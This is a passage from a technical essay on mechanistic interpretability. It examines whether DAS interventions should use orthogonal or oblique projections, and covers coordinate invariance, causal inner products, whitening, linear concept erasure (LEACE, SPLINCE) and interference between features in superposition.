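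All of these are reasons of convenience. None of them is evidence that a network keeps its variables in perpendicular subspaces.

### The same network with different angles

Changing the coordinates can change which directions are perpendicular, often without changing the network's behavior. For example, suppose we double the weights into the second neuron of the 20-degree network and halve the weight out of it. The neuron's value is then twice as large but counts half as much, so the network's output is the same on every input.

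The two feature directions, which used to be perpendicular, are now $(0.94, 0.68)$ and $(-0.34, 1.88)$. They are 64 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.43 when scaled to length one, so no rotation can separate them. The best rotation passes fifteen of the sixteen swaps of the first variable, which is no better than swapping the first neuron without rotating. An oblique map that halves the second neuron and then rotates by −20 degrees still passes all sixteen. The network's computation hasn't changed, but the best IIA that DAS can reach has fallen from 100% to 94%.

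In general, let $B$ be an invertible matrix that replaces each activation $h$ with $Bh$, and let the next weights absorb $B^{-1}$. The parts of a swap then change as follows:

| Object | After the change | Preserved by every invertible $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Writing vector $u$ | $Bu$ | Adding it has the same effect |
| Reading vector $a$ | $B^{-\top}a$ | It reads the same value |
| Swap $P$ | $BPB^{-1}$ | It is still a projection |
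| Angle between two writing vectors | Usually different | Only whether they are parallel |

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, criticize researchers for overlooking this difference between reading vectors and writing vectors. Researchers store both as lists of $d$ numbers, so they compare them by cosine or add a classifier's weights to the activation. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts reading vectors into writing vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that sends everything to zero. Any useful conversion needs an inner product. An orthogonal swap uses the same vectors for reading and writing, so it implicitly uses the ordinary Euclidean inner product.

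### Where ordinary angles have a special status

How serious this objection is depends on the place in the network, because real architectures can't absorb every change of coordinates.

| Place in the network | Changes the weights can absorb | Are ordinary angles preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys in an attention head | Any invertible map, in ordinary dot-product attention | No |
| Hidden layer after a ReLU | Reordering neurons and rescaling each by a positive factor | No |
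| Main activation of a transformer with root-mean-square normalization | Rotations, reflections and a common rescaling | Yes |

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the inner products between queries and keys determine which tokens influence which. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix $B$ and every key by $B^{-\top}$ leaves those inner products unchanged. Yao and colleagues show that the function the network computes therefore doesn't determine the angles between keys. Rotary position encoding, which many language models use, reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

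The stretch from the example works in a ReLU layer because doubling a neuron's input doubles its output. Geiger and colleagues' network for comparing pairs of objects has ReLU layers, so rescaling its neurons in the same way would not change its answers.

The residual stream, the main activation of a transformer, is different because of normalization. Before each block, many models divide the activation by its root-mean-square size, which is proportional to its Euclidean length. A stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, so no fixed change in the next weights can undo it. Other models also subtract the mean of the coordinates first, which further restricts the allowed rotations. The objection is therefore weakest for the residual stream, which most applications of DAS to language models target.

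Training can break the symmetry even where the architecture doesn't. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A rotation leaves this sum unchanged, but a stretch usually changes it. In the 20-degree network, the sum is 4 before the stretch and 6.25 after it. But weight decay doesn't always favor perpendicular features. If the change of coordinates shrinks the direction that doesn't affect the output and rescales the other, the sum falls toward 2.83 and the two feature directions become nearly parallel.

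Optimizers also depend on the coordinates. Rotating a network's starting weights and running plain gradient descent produces the rotated version of the same network, but stretching the weights sends training along a different path. The widely used optimizer Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so even a rotation changes its path. Training with Adam therefore depends on which directions line up with individual neurons, not only on Euclidean angles.

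*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives the most direct argument for using the Euclidean inner product to define perpendicular. It analyzes a simplified model of next-word prediction and finds that gradient descent can put independent concepts in directions that are nearly perpendicular under this inner product, even though the loss function doesn't favor it. This is a plausible reason for rotations to work well on variables that are independent in the training data, but it gives less support for using them on variables that tend to occur together.

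A researcher who studies one trained network could also reply that its angles are definite. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone who generalizes from the angles must show that they are stable across training runs. Even when angles are meaningful, features need not be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy models in ordinary coordinates, and the features still formed a pentagon.

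### An inner product built from the output vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose replacing the Euclidean inner product with one that reflects meaning. They work at the last step of a language model, where the final activation $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$ meets an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$:

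$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\big).$$

Multiplying every output vector by $B$ and every final activation by $B^{-\top}$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it can't determine the inner product. This argument holds even if the architecture can't make the change, because it only requires that the loss would be the same if it did.

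Something else therefore has to determine the inner product, and Park and colleagues choose it by considering which concepts can vary independently. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. For example, male versus female is separable from English versus French, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English versus French is not separable from English versus Russian. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

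To find one, they assume that if a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept reveals nothing about its value for a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for example, doesn't reveal whether it refers to a man or a woman. Together with some technical conditions, this restricts the inner product to a family with $d$ free positive numbers. They have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

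$$\langle \gamma, \gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\Sigma_{\text{out}}^{-1}\gamma',$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{out}}$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. If $B$ multiplies the output vectors, the covariance becomes $B\Sigma_{\text{out}}B^\top$, and the value of the inner product stays the same. It therefore avoids the objection to Euclidean angles.

This inner product also converts reading vectors into writing vectors. The output vector of "queen" minus that of "king" is a reading vector for the final activation, because its dot product with the activation is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Multiplying it by $\Sigma_{\text{out}}^{-1}$ gives a writing vector that should change the gender of the next word without changing any concept separable from gender.

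Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Adding the writing vector for male versus female raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king". After "Long live the", adding the vector at strength 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word, and at 0.3 "king" was no longer in the top five.

Most pairs of the 27 concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in magnitude. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* examines this work and a follow-up on categories and hierarchies, and finds that the reported orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Yao and colleagues cite a related argument by Golechha and others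 that whitening can itself make directions nearly perpendicular. Chance explains less well why related concepts, such as the language pairs, had clearly larger inner products with one another, or why capitalization overlapped with most of the language pairs, whose languages have different rules for capital letters.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) still uses the causal inner product to place words and contexts in one space before studying hierarchies of concepts. But Park and colleagues derived this inner product only for the last step of the model and leave intermediate layers to future work. DAS usually operates on intermediate layers, where the remaining computation involves more than a single inner product with the vocabulary.

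### A negative test across 17 models

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps carry concept vectors from one language to another. In one version, they fitted the rotation that best matches the two sets of vectors, a method called Procrustes alignment. In a second version, they whitened each space with the covariance of its output vectors, fitted the rotation there, and converted back. If the causal geometry captures meaning, the whitened version should do better.

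Any benefit from the covariance could come from its particular directions (its eigenvectors) or from the variance along each one (its eigenvalues). To separate the two, Acharya and colleagues built fake covariances with the true variances but random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, using the real covariance beat plain Procrustes alignment in 50.3% of comparisons and using the fake ones beat it in 51.0%, with no significant difference ($p = 0.95$). They conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions and not from the particular directions the theory picks out.

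The result is clear for this task, but it has limited bearing on swaps. Even the real version beat plain alignment only slightly more than half the time, so there was almost no benefit to attribute to the true directions. The method also whitens with $\Sigma_{\text{out}}^{-1/2}$, which Park and colleagues' theory uses for output vectors. The theory uses $\Sigma_{\text{out}}^{1/2}$ for activations, so a failure to carry activation directions across languages in this way would not contradict it. The test also doesn't include swapping a variable inside a network and checking the output.

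The paper's other main finding partly fits the theory. In all 17 models, concept directions measured in activations leaned toward directions in which the output vectors vary little, and in 13 of them they did so more than random directions of the same length. Differences between output vectors, which Acharya and colleagues examined in four models, leaned the other way. Park and colleagues' formula would tend to produce this contrast, because multiplying by $\Sigma_{\text{out}}^{-1}$ shifts weight toward low-variance directions. However, the formula doesn't predict that the weights of linear classifiers, which are reading vectors, would also lean toward low-variance directions, as they did.

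### DAS in whitened coordinates

A researcher can keep the rotation and change the inner product by whitening the activations first. Let $\Sigma_h$ be the covariance matrix of the activations at the chosen layer, measured over some set of inputs. Multiplying by $\Sigma_h^{-1/2}$ gives uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance one. The researcher then runs DAS on these coordinates and converts the result back before the network continues.

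If DAS finds $k$ perpendicular unit vectors $V$ in the whitened coordinates, the swap in the original coordinates is

$$P = \Sigma_h^{1/2}\,VV^\top\,\Sigma_h^{-1/2}.$$

This has the form $UA^\top$, with writing vectors $U = \Sigma_h^{1/2}V$ and reading vectors $A = \Sigma_h^{-1/2}V$. Therefore

$$A = \Sigma_h^{-1}U, \qquad A^\top U = V^\top V = I .$$

So orthogonal DAS in whitened coordinates is an oblique swap in the original ones, and each reading vector is the inverse covariance times the corresponding writing vector. This swap is also orthogonal in the original coordinates only if $\Sigma_h$ maps the swapped subspace to itself, as it does when the subspace is the span of a few principal components.

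The method learns no extra parameters from the swaps. The search still covers only the $k(d-k)$ numbers that specify a subspace, and the covariance determines the rest of the swap. A general oblique swap has $2k(d-k)$ parameters. But the researcher must estimate the covariance, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when $d = 4096$. With too few activations, the estimate has no inverse.

Whitened DAS also avoids the dependence on coordinates. If $B$ multiplies every activation, the covariance becomes $B\Sigma_hB^\top$. A writing vector $u$ becomes $Bu$, and its reading vector becomes

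$$(B\Sigma_hB^\top)^{-1}Bu = B^{-\top}\Sigma_h^{-1}u,$$

which is how a reading vector should change. The available swaps are therefore the same before and after. In the 20-degree network, with all four inputs equally common, whitened DAS can pass all sixteen swaps whether or not someone has stretched the second neuron.

The result now depends on the inputs used to measure the covariance. Suppose the activation is a sum of $d$ linearly independent feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value. After whitening, two feature directions are perpendicular only if the corresponding entry of the inverse covariance of the feature values is zero. If all the features are uncorrelated, whitening makes all their directions perpendicular, however much they overlapped before. If there are two features with a correlation of 0.4, the cosine between their whitened directions is −0.4. In the earlier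 example, where the overlap was 0.5, whitening would therefore have reduced the error only slightly. If the overlap had been 0.1, whitening would have increased the error.

This follows from Haufe and colleagues' formula for turning a filter into a pattern. In whitened DAS, the values that the swap reads are uncorrelated and have variance one, so the formula reduces to $U = \Sigma_hA$. Whitened DAS therefore always writes along the pattern of its reading vectors, which includes part of any correlated feature.

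Researchers who design the inputs can partly control this by balancing them so that the variables are independent. That isn't possible for some variables, such as country and continent in RAVEL, because a real city's country determines its continent. A set of inputs designed for a small task may also vary along only a few directions, which makes the covariance singular.

A common remedy adds a small multiple of the identity, replacing $\Sigma_h$ with $\Sigma_h + \tau I$. Increasing $\tau$ moves the method continuously from whitened DAS, at $\tau = 0$, toward ordinary DAS, as $\tau$ becomes very large. Some $\tau > 0$ is probably necessary in language models, where a few directions account for most of the variance. If the largest variance is 10,000 times the smallest, a one-dimensional whitened swap can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 50.

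### Erasing a concept with the least damage

Research on concept erasure offers a case in which a proof determines whether the projection should be orthogonal. The aim is to change activations so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept from them, for example to stop a model from using gender. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when every coordinate of the changed activations has zero covariance with the concept. If a matrix $E$ performs the erasure, the condition is

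$$E\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0,$$

where $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between the activations and the concept $z$. This fixes a set of directions that $E$ must remove but leaves open where $E$ should send everything else. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, because the nearest point in a subspace is always the one directly below. But the erasure doesn't have to land in the subspace perpendicular to the directions it removes, so that fact doesn't settle which erasure is best.

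The erasure that changes the activations least, on average, whitens them, projects orthogonally, and then undoes the whitening. It is therefore generally an oblique projection. The covariance of the data determines this projection, and it is the best erasure under every inner product because the part it removes is uncorrelated with the part it keeps. Any other valid erasure removes the same part plus something uncorrelated with it, which can only increase the average squared change.

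The difference is large in practice. *LEACE* removes information about parts of speech from every layer of seven language models and compares its oblique projection with SAL, an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with the oblique projection and to 3.24 with the orthogonal one. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The oblique projection did less damage in all seven models. The gap was smallest in Pythia 6.9B, at 3.57 against 4.17. Some of the gap may not come from the angle of projection, because SAL also doesn't correct for the average activation.

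*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) uses the remaining freedom differently, to protect a second variable $y$. Its method, SPLINCE (spelled SPLICE in some versions of the paper), adds the condition $E\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy}$, which keeps the covariance between the activations and $y$ unchanged, and minimizes the average change subject to both conditions. The result is again an oblique projection. One intended use of SPLINCE is to remove gender bias from a model while keeping grammatical gender.

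The two-feature example shows how these erasures differ. Suppose both features have mean zero and variance one, with an overlap of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.4, and we want to erase variable 1. Every valid erasure removes the direction $u_1 + 0.4\,u_2$. All that can remain is a multiple of $t = x_2 - 0.4\,x_1$, the part of variable 2 that variable 1 doesn't predict.

| Erasure of variable 1 | New $x_1$ | New $x_2$ | Mean squared change |
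|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $-0.58\,t$ | $0.77\,t$ | 2.00 |
| LEACE | 0 | $t$ | 1.56 |
| SPLINCE, protecting variable 2 | $0.48\,t$ | $1.19\,t$ | 1.86 |

A new linear classifier trained on any of these activations would have the same information, $t$. Holstege and colleagues prove in general that if someone retrains a linear classifier without regularization after the erasure, all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions. The choice of projection matters when the later layers stay frozen, because they receive different values and can't adapt. Swaps always take place in a frozen network, so the subspace a swap writes to always matters.

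### Why the best erasure may be the wrong swap

Swapping the part that LEACE removes between inputs works as an intervention on variable 1 if variable 1 is uncorrelated with every other feature. In the two-feature example without correlation, it is exactly the oblique swap $u_1a_1^\top$. With a correlation of 0.4, the removed part is $x_1(u_1 + 0.4\,u_2)$, so swapping it would shift variable 2 by $0.4\,\delta_1$. An erasure should change variable 2 in this way, because a classifier could otherwise use it to predict variable 1. A swap should leave variable 2 unchanged, because in the algorithm variable 2 keeps its base value even when that value is unusual in combination with the source's value of variable 1.

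SPLINCE doesn't fix this, because a swap has to preserve $x_2$ on every input. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the activations and variable 2 over the whole dataset, but on a single input it replaces $x_2$ with $1.19\,t$.

The two tasks also have different standards of success. LEACE keeps the average change small to limit damage to the activation's other contents. Researchers judge a swap by whether the output matches the algorithm, and a correct swap may need a large change, for instance when the source and base have very different values. The proof that oblique erasures do the least damage therefore shows that orthogonal projections aren't always the least damaging choice, but it doesn't identify the right map for DAS.

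### How permissive a comparison should be

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they compare brain activity with models, or one model of neural activity with another. They usually allow some transformation between the two sets of activity before measuring how well they match, and the result depends on which transformations they allow. The strictest rule requires individual neurons to correspond, while looser rules allow any rotation or any invertible linear map.

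*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) develops its theory for all invertible linear maps but notes that most existing work uses only orthogonal ones. It gives two reasons: orthogonal maps preserve distances and angles, which makes it possible to define a distance between models, and they leave fewer maps that fit equally well. For example, if two systems each have several patterns of activity that decay at different rates, a general linear map can match the patterns and still rescale each one by any factor without affecting the fit. If the true map is a rotation and only rotations are allowed, the patterns can change at most in sign. Non-orthogonal maps are still valuable, according to the paper, because some systems are related by a stretch.

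The second reason matters less for DAS, since rescaling a variable's coordinates cancels in a swap. Another objection to permissive maps applies more directly. As Yao and colleagues recount, Kornblith and others showed in 2019 that if two networks have at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear differences usually can't tell them apart, because some linear map fits the data exactly. Covariance estimates have the same weakness, so whitened DAS needs more activations than the layer has dimensions. DAS has a safeguard that these comparisons lack, because its map must produce the right output from a network whose weights stay fixed. The strength of that safeguard depends on how many different swaps the researcher tests and whether the map was fitted to those same swaps.

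## Interference when there are more features than dimensions

In the two-feature example, the oblique swap was exact because the plane had one dimension for each feature. When features outnumber dimensions, no invertible linear map can eliminate all interference between them. An oblique map can still reduce it if the activations vary more in some directions than in others.

### At most d separable directions

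Suppose a layer stores $n$ features with directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of length one. To read all of them exactly, a researcher needs reading vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with $\langle a_i, u_i\rangle = 1$ and $\langle a_i, u_j\rangle = 0$ for every other feature $j$. With the reading vectors as the columns of $A$ and the feature directions as the columns of $W$, the requirement is

$$A^\top W = I_n .$$

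Both matrices have $d$ rows, so their product has rank at most $d$. The identity matrix on the right has rank $n$, so $n$ can't exceed $d$.

Swaps have the same limit. A swap of feature 1 is exact if $Pu_1 = u_1$ and $Pu_j = 0$ for every other feature $j$. If $u_1$ is a linear combination of the other directions, the second condition implies $Pu_1 = 0$, which contradicts the first. When $n > d$, the directions are linearly dependent, so no such $P$ exists for at least two features. A feature whose direction lies outside the span of the others can still be separated from them, even when $n > d$.

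*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) addresses this limit in a formal theory of causal abstraction. If two concepts have perpendicular directions in a plane, each pair of settings corresponds to exactly one activation. With three concepts in the plane, the correspondence is no longer one-to-one, so the theory needs a looser definition of a causal model.

The rank limit rules out exact separation, but approximate separation may be enough. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, say that a feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder recovers it to a chosen accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder does. Shi and colleagues compare linear and non-linear decoders on two features that have opposite directions in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability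 $p$ and otherwise 0. A linear decoder explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A decoder with a ReLU explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of it, or about 95% for $p = 0.05$. The network may therefore still be able to use a feature easily even if a linear map can't isolate it.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest case with no opposite directions has three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

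$$u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad u_2 = \Big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big), \qquad u_3 = \Big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big).$$

Suppose only features 1 and 2 can be active. The reading vector for feature 1 must have an inner product of 1 with $u_1$ and 0 with $u_2$, and the only such vector is $(1, 1/\sqrt3)$. If only features 1 and 3 can be active, the reading vector must be $(1, -1/\sqrt3)$, so no single vector works for both cases.

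| Reading vector for feature 1 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 | Response to feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1/\sqrt3)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $(1, -1/\sqrt3)$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $u_1 = (1, 0)$ | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| $\tfrac23 u_1$ | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Each row sums to zero because the three feature directions sum to zero. Any vector that reads feature 1 correctly, with a response of 1, therefore has responses to the other two features that sum to −1. Choosing a different such vector changes only how that total is split between the two.

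This can make an oblique swap worse than an orthogonal one. Suppose a researcher fits an oblique swap on inputs where feature 3 never appears and finds the exact solution, which reads with $(1, 1/\sqrt3)$ and writes along $u_1$. In a later source input, features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, and the base input has neither feature. The reading is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the oblique swap copies nothing, while an orthogonal swap along $u_1$ copies half of the intended change.

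The usual linear reader for overlapping directions is the pseudoinverse. When several combinations of feature values would produce the same activation, it returns the one with the smallest sum of squares. Here $WW^\top = \tfrac32 I$, so

$$W^{+} = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} = \tfrac23 W^\top .$$

Each reading vector is its feature direction multiplied by 2/3, as in the last row of the table. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance one, this scaling shrinks every reading toward zero and lowers its mean squared error from 1/2 to 1/3. Shi and colleagues show that the error falls by a factor of $n/d$ whenever the directions are evenly spread, meaning $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity. A swap can't use this improvement because it has to copy feature 1 in full. Restoring the reading vector to its original scale gives the orthogonal swap $u_1u_1^\top$. An oblique map has no advantage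 over an orthogonal one when the directions are evenly spread and the features vary equally.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a similar case in a trained network. The network encodes 100 features in fewer neurons, and its decoder has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder. Replacing the decoder with that pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%. Because the features' codes overlap little, the pseudoinverse is close to a scaled transpose of the encoder, so the network reads each feature from essentially the same neurons that encode it.

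In the plane, a nonlinear function can read feature 1 exactly if feature values are never negative and at most two features are active. Every activation then lies in one of three sectors, each between two feature directions, and only those two features can be active. The function can therefore use the vector $(1, 1/\sqrt3)$ in one sector and $(1, -1/\sqrt3)$ in another, and return zero in the third. A linear map can't do this because it has to use the same vector everywhere.

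### The best linear reading vector

When directions aren't evenly spread, or some features vary more than others, tilting the reading vector can help. Let the features be uncorrelated, with variances $s_j^2$, and measure everything relative to its average. (The averages cancel in a swap anyway.) The activation is $h = \sum_j x_ju_j$, and its covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_h = \sum_j s_j^2\,u_ju_j^\top .$$

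The best vector for reading feature $i$ minimizes the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top h - x_i)^2\big]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$\Sigma_h\,a = \mathbb{E}[h\,x_i] = s_i^2\,u_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = s_i^2\,\Sigma_h^{-1}u_i .$$

The second step uses the assumption that the features are uncorrelated, which removes every term except feature $i$'s own. For a swap, we rescale $a$ so that its inner product with $u_i$ is 1:

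$$a_i = \frac{\Sigma_h^{-1}u_i}{u_i^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}u_i} .$$

Among all vectors that read feature $i$ at full strength, this one has the least interference on average. Its formula is the inverse of the one Haufe and colleagues use to turn a filter into a pattern. Whitened DAS uses the same reading vector whenever it writes along $u_i$.

The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, because most of the interference is in those directions. If activations vary equally in all directions, $\Sigma_h$ is a multiple of the identity, so the best reading vector is $u_i$ and the best swap is orthogonal. As with whitened DAS, the same is true if $u_i$ is a principal component of the activations. Otherwise, the best reading vector tilts away from $u_i$.

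For example, if feature 3 in the plane has a variance of 9 and the other two have a variance of 1, the best reading vector for feature 1 is $(1, -0.46)$, which is most of the way from $u_1$ to the vector with zero response to feature 3. Its response to feature 3 is only −0.1, but its response to feature 2 is −0.9. The mean squared interference is $0.81 + 9 \times 0.01 = 0.9$, compared with 2.5 for a reading along $u_1$. The error is clearly smaller for typical inputs, but larger for inputs on which only feature 2 changes.

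Using the best reading vector instead of $u_i$ can reduce the variance of the reading by a factor of at most $(r+1)^2/4r$, where $r$ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction divided by the smallest. This factor is 1 for $r = 1$, about 1.6 for $r = 4$ and about 25 for $r = 100$.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, apply the same correction to language models. To classify statements as true or false, they take the difference between the average activations for true and false statements and multiply it by an inverse covariance matrix. They explain that this avoids interference from a feature whose direction overlaps with the truth direction, and they prove that under certain assumptions, logistic regression finds the same vector.

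To change how the model treats a statement, however, they add the untilted difference to the activations. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as true statements, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the untilted direction from statements about cities scored 0.77 for turning false into true, while the logistic regression vector scored 0.13. The untilted direction did better in all ten comparisons in this model and in seven of ten in the 70-billion-parameter version, where the margins were often small. These experiments add a fixed vector instead of swapping, but they support tilting the reading vector and leaving the writing vector untilted.

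### Features that are far from perpendicular

Elhage and colleagues' superposition hypothesis describes features as having "almost-orthogonal" directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that accurate linear reading doesn't require this. A linear reading of feature $i$ is accurate if its reading vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. Those directions can overlap substantially with one another, and so can the reading vectors.

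The construction uses unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$, $p$ and $q$, all nearly perpendicular to one another. Feature $i$ gets the writing vector $c_i + \lambda p$ and the reading vector $c_i + \lambda q$. The inner product of a feature's reading vector with its own writing vector is close to 1, and the inner product with another feature's writing vector contains only small terms. For $\lambda = 3$, any two writing vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's reading vector is about 84 degrees from its own writing vector.

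An oblique swap can separate these features almost perfectly, whereas an orthogonal swap along a feature's own direction picks up 0.9 of the change in every other feature. The difference comes from the shared component $p$, along which the activations usually vary far more than in other directions. An orthogonal swap along $c_i$ would also read the features accurately in this construction, but it would leave out the $p$ component, which makes up nine tenths of the squared length of the vector it should write.

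Because these vectors overlap heavily, an oblique swap with them can stretch a difference by a factor of about 10, and it would amplify noise along $q$ just as much. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all reading and writing vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are nearly exact, then each feature's two vectors must almost coincide and different features must be nearly perpendicular. So features are nearly perpendicular when the network has to read them with short vectors, for example to limit noise, but not simply because there are more features than dimensions.

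In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a toy network without a ReLU to store 100 features in two dimensions. Each training input had one target feature, with a value between 0 and 1, and some others with values up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target. When they tested the features one at a time, the correct output was the largest for 31 of the 100, far more than the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a plane.

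Commenters objected that this loss makes the task too easy, because it doesn't penalize the network when absent features appear to be present. This objection is serious for swaps. If 31 directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors are less than 12 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.98. Picking the largest output still identifies a single active feature, but a swap along one direction also moves nearly all of each neighbor's contribution. Roe and Goldstein, who spent about 30 hours on the project and say they aren't confident in the findings, agree that the result depends on this choice of loss.

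### How much a swap picks up

In a wide layer, the overlap between two feature directions can be small, but many features may contribute to the interference at once. If the feature directions are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is $1/d$, because the squared components of a unit vector along $d$ perpendicular axes sum to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average. The overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative.

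Now swap one feature along its own direction. Suppose $K$ other features differ between base and source, each by 1 in either direction. Each adds an independent error with variance $1/d$, so the typical total error is

$$\sqrt{K/d} .$$

| Other features that differ, $K$ | Typical error, $d = 768$ | Typical error, $d = 4096$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

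The value of the swapped variable is 1 on this scale, so 50 other features at $d = 4096$ produce an error of about 11%. Features with the same value in the base and the source cancel. $K$ is 50 if 25 features are active in each input and none in both, but it may be much smaller if the two inputs differ by a single word.

Large errors are rare under these assumptions. A bound in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) implies that the error exceeds 0.5 in fewer than one in 10,000 cases for $K = 50$ and $d = 4096$. A guarantee for every possible combination of active features requires many more dimensions. Suppose there are 65,536 features, up to 50 are active at once, and every reading must be accurate to within 0.5. Vompa's formula gives about 6,600 dimensions for a 99% chance of success on a combination chosen in advance, while the random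 construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 540,000 to cover all combinations at once. They prove that any linear method for doing so, including one with separate reading and writing vectors, needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features.

A network could try to choose better directions than random ones, but the Welch bound limits how much this can help. For $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, the largest overlap satisfies

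$$\max_{i\neq j}\,|\langle u_i, u_j\rangle| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} .$$

Shi and colleagues derive the lower bound on the largest overlap from the matrix $W^\top W$, which contains all the inner products between feature vectors. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/d$. This sum equals the sum of all the squared inner products. Subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries and dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries, $n(n-1)$, shows that the average squared overlap is at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$, so the largest squared overlap is too.

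For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 0.5, and vectors 120 degrees apart attain it. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0151. Random directions have a typical overlap of 0.0156, so on average they are close to the best possible. Their largest overlap, about 0.1 among two billion pairs, leaves more room for improvement.

An oblique map can't get around this either. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have variance one. The best reading vector for feature $i$ then leaves interference with variance $1/\ell_i - 1$, where $\ell_i = u_i^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}u_i$. The numbers $\ell_i$ always add up to $d$, so their average is $d/n$, and the average interference variance can't be lower than

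$$\frac{n}{d} - 1 .$$

When feature directions are random and each feature is read along its own direction, the interference is about $n/d$. Choosing the best oblique reading vectors therefore removes only a fraction $d/n$ of the interference variance. That fraction is half when there are twice as many features as dimensions. It is 6% when there are sixteen times as many, and the typical error in the example with 50 features falls from 0.110 to 0.107. An oblique map therefore has almost no advantage over an orthogonal one when a layer has far more features than dimensions and the features vary about equally.

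Real features need not have random directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model makes concepts interfere because they are related. In its example, the features for the options in a hand game share one subspace, and the features for a coin share another subspace orthogonal to the first. Swapping one option would then pick up a lot of interference from the other options and none from the coin. The $\sqrt{K/d}$ estimate can therefore be much too low for related features.

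### Where the error ends up

A one-dimensional swap with reading vector $a$ and writing vector $w$ adds

$$\Big(\sum_j \delta_j\,\langle a, u_j\rangle\Big)\,w$$

to the base activation, where $\delta_j$ is the change in feature $j$ from base to source. Both vectors can be wrong, and a swap with several dimensions can also move features that the algorithm doesn't include.

| Error | Cause | When it disappears |
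|---|---|---|
| Wrong value read | The reading vector overlaps other features' directions | The other features agree in base and source |
| Another variable overwritten | The writing vector differs from the variable's feature direction | The swap writes no change |
| Unmodeled features carried along | The swap includes directions that contain parts of these features | These features agree in base and source |

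The $\sqrt{K/d}$ estimate measures the error in reading a feature's value, not the effects of overwriting it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) points out that when features are strongly aligned, changing one also changes the influence of the others. Some of this is normal for the network. If feature 1 really changed, the activation would move along $u_1$ and interfere with later layers' readings of other features. A swap that writes along $u_1$ causes the same interference. The write is wrong only if its direction $w$ differs from that of $u_1$, because it then adds a combination of features that a real change in feature 1 would not produce.

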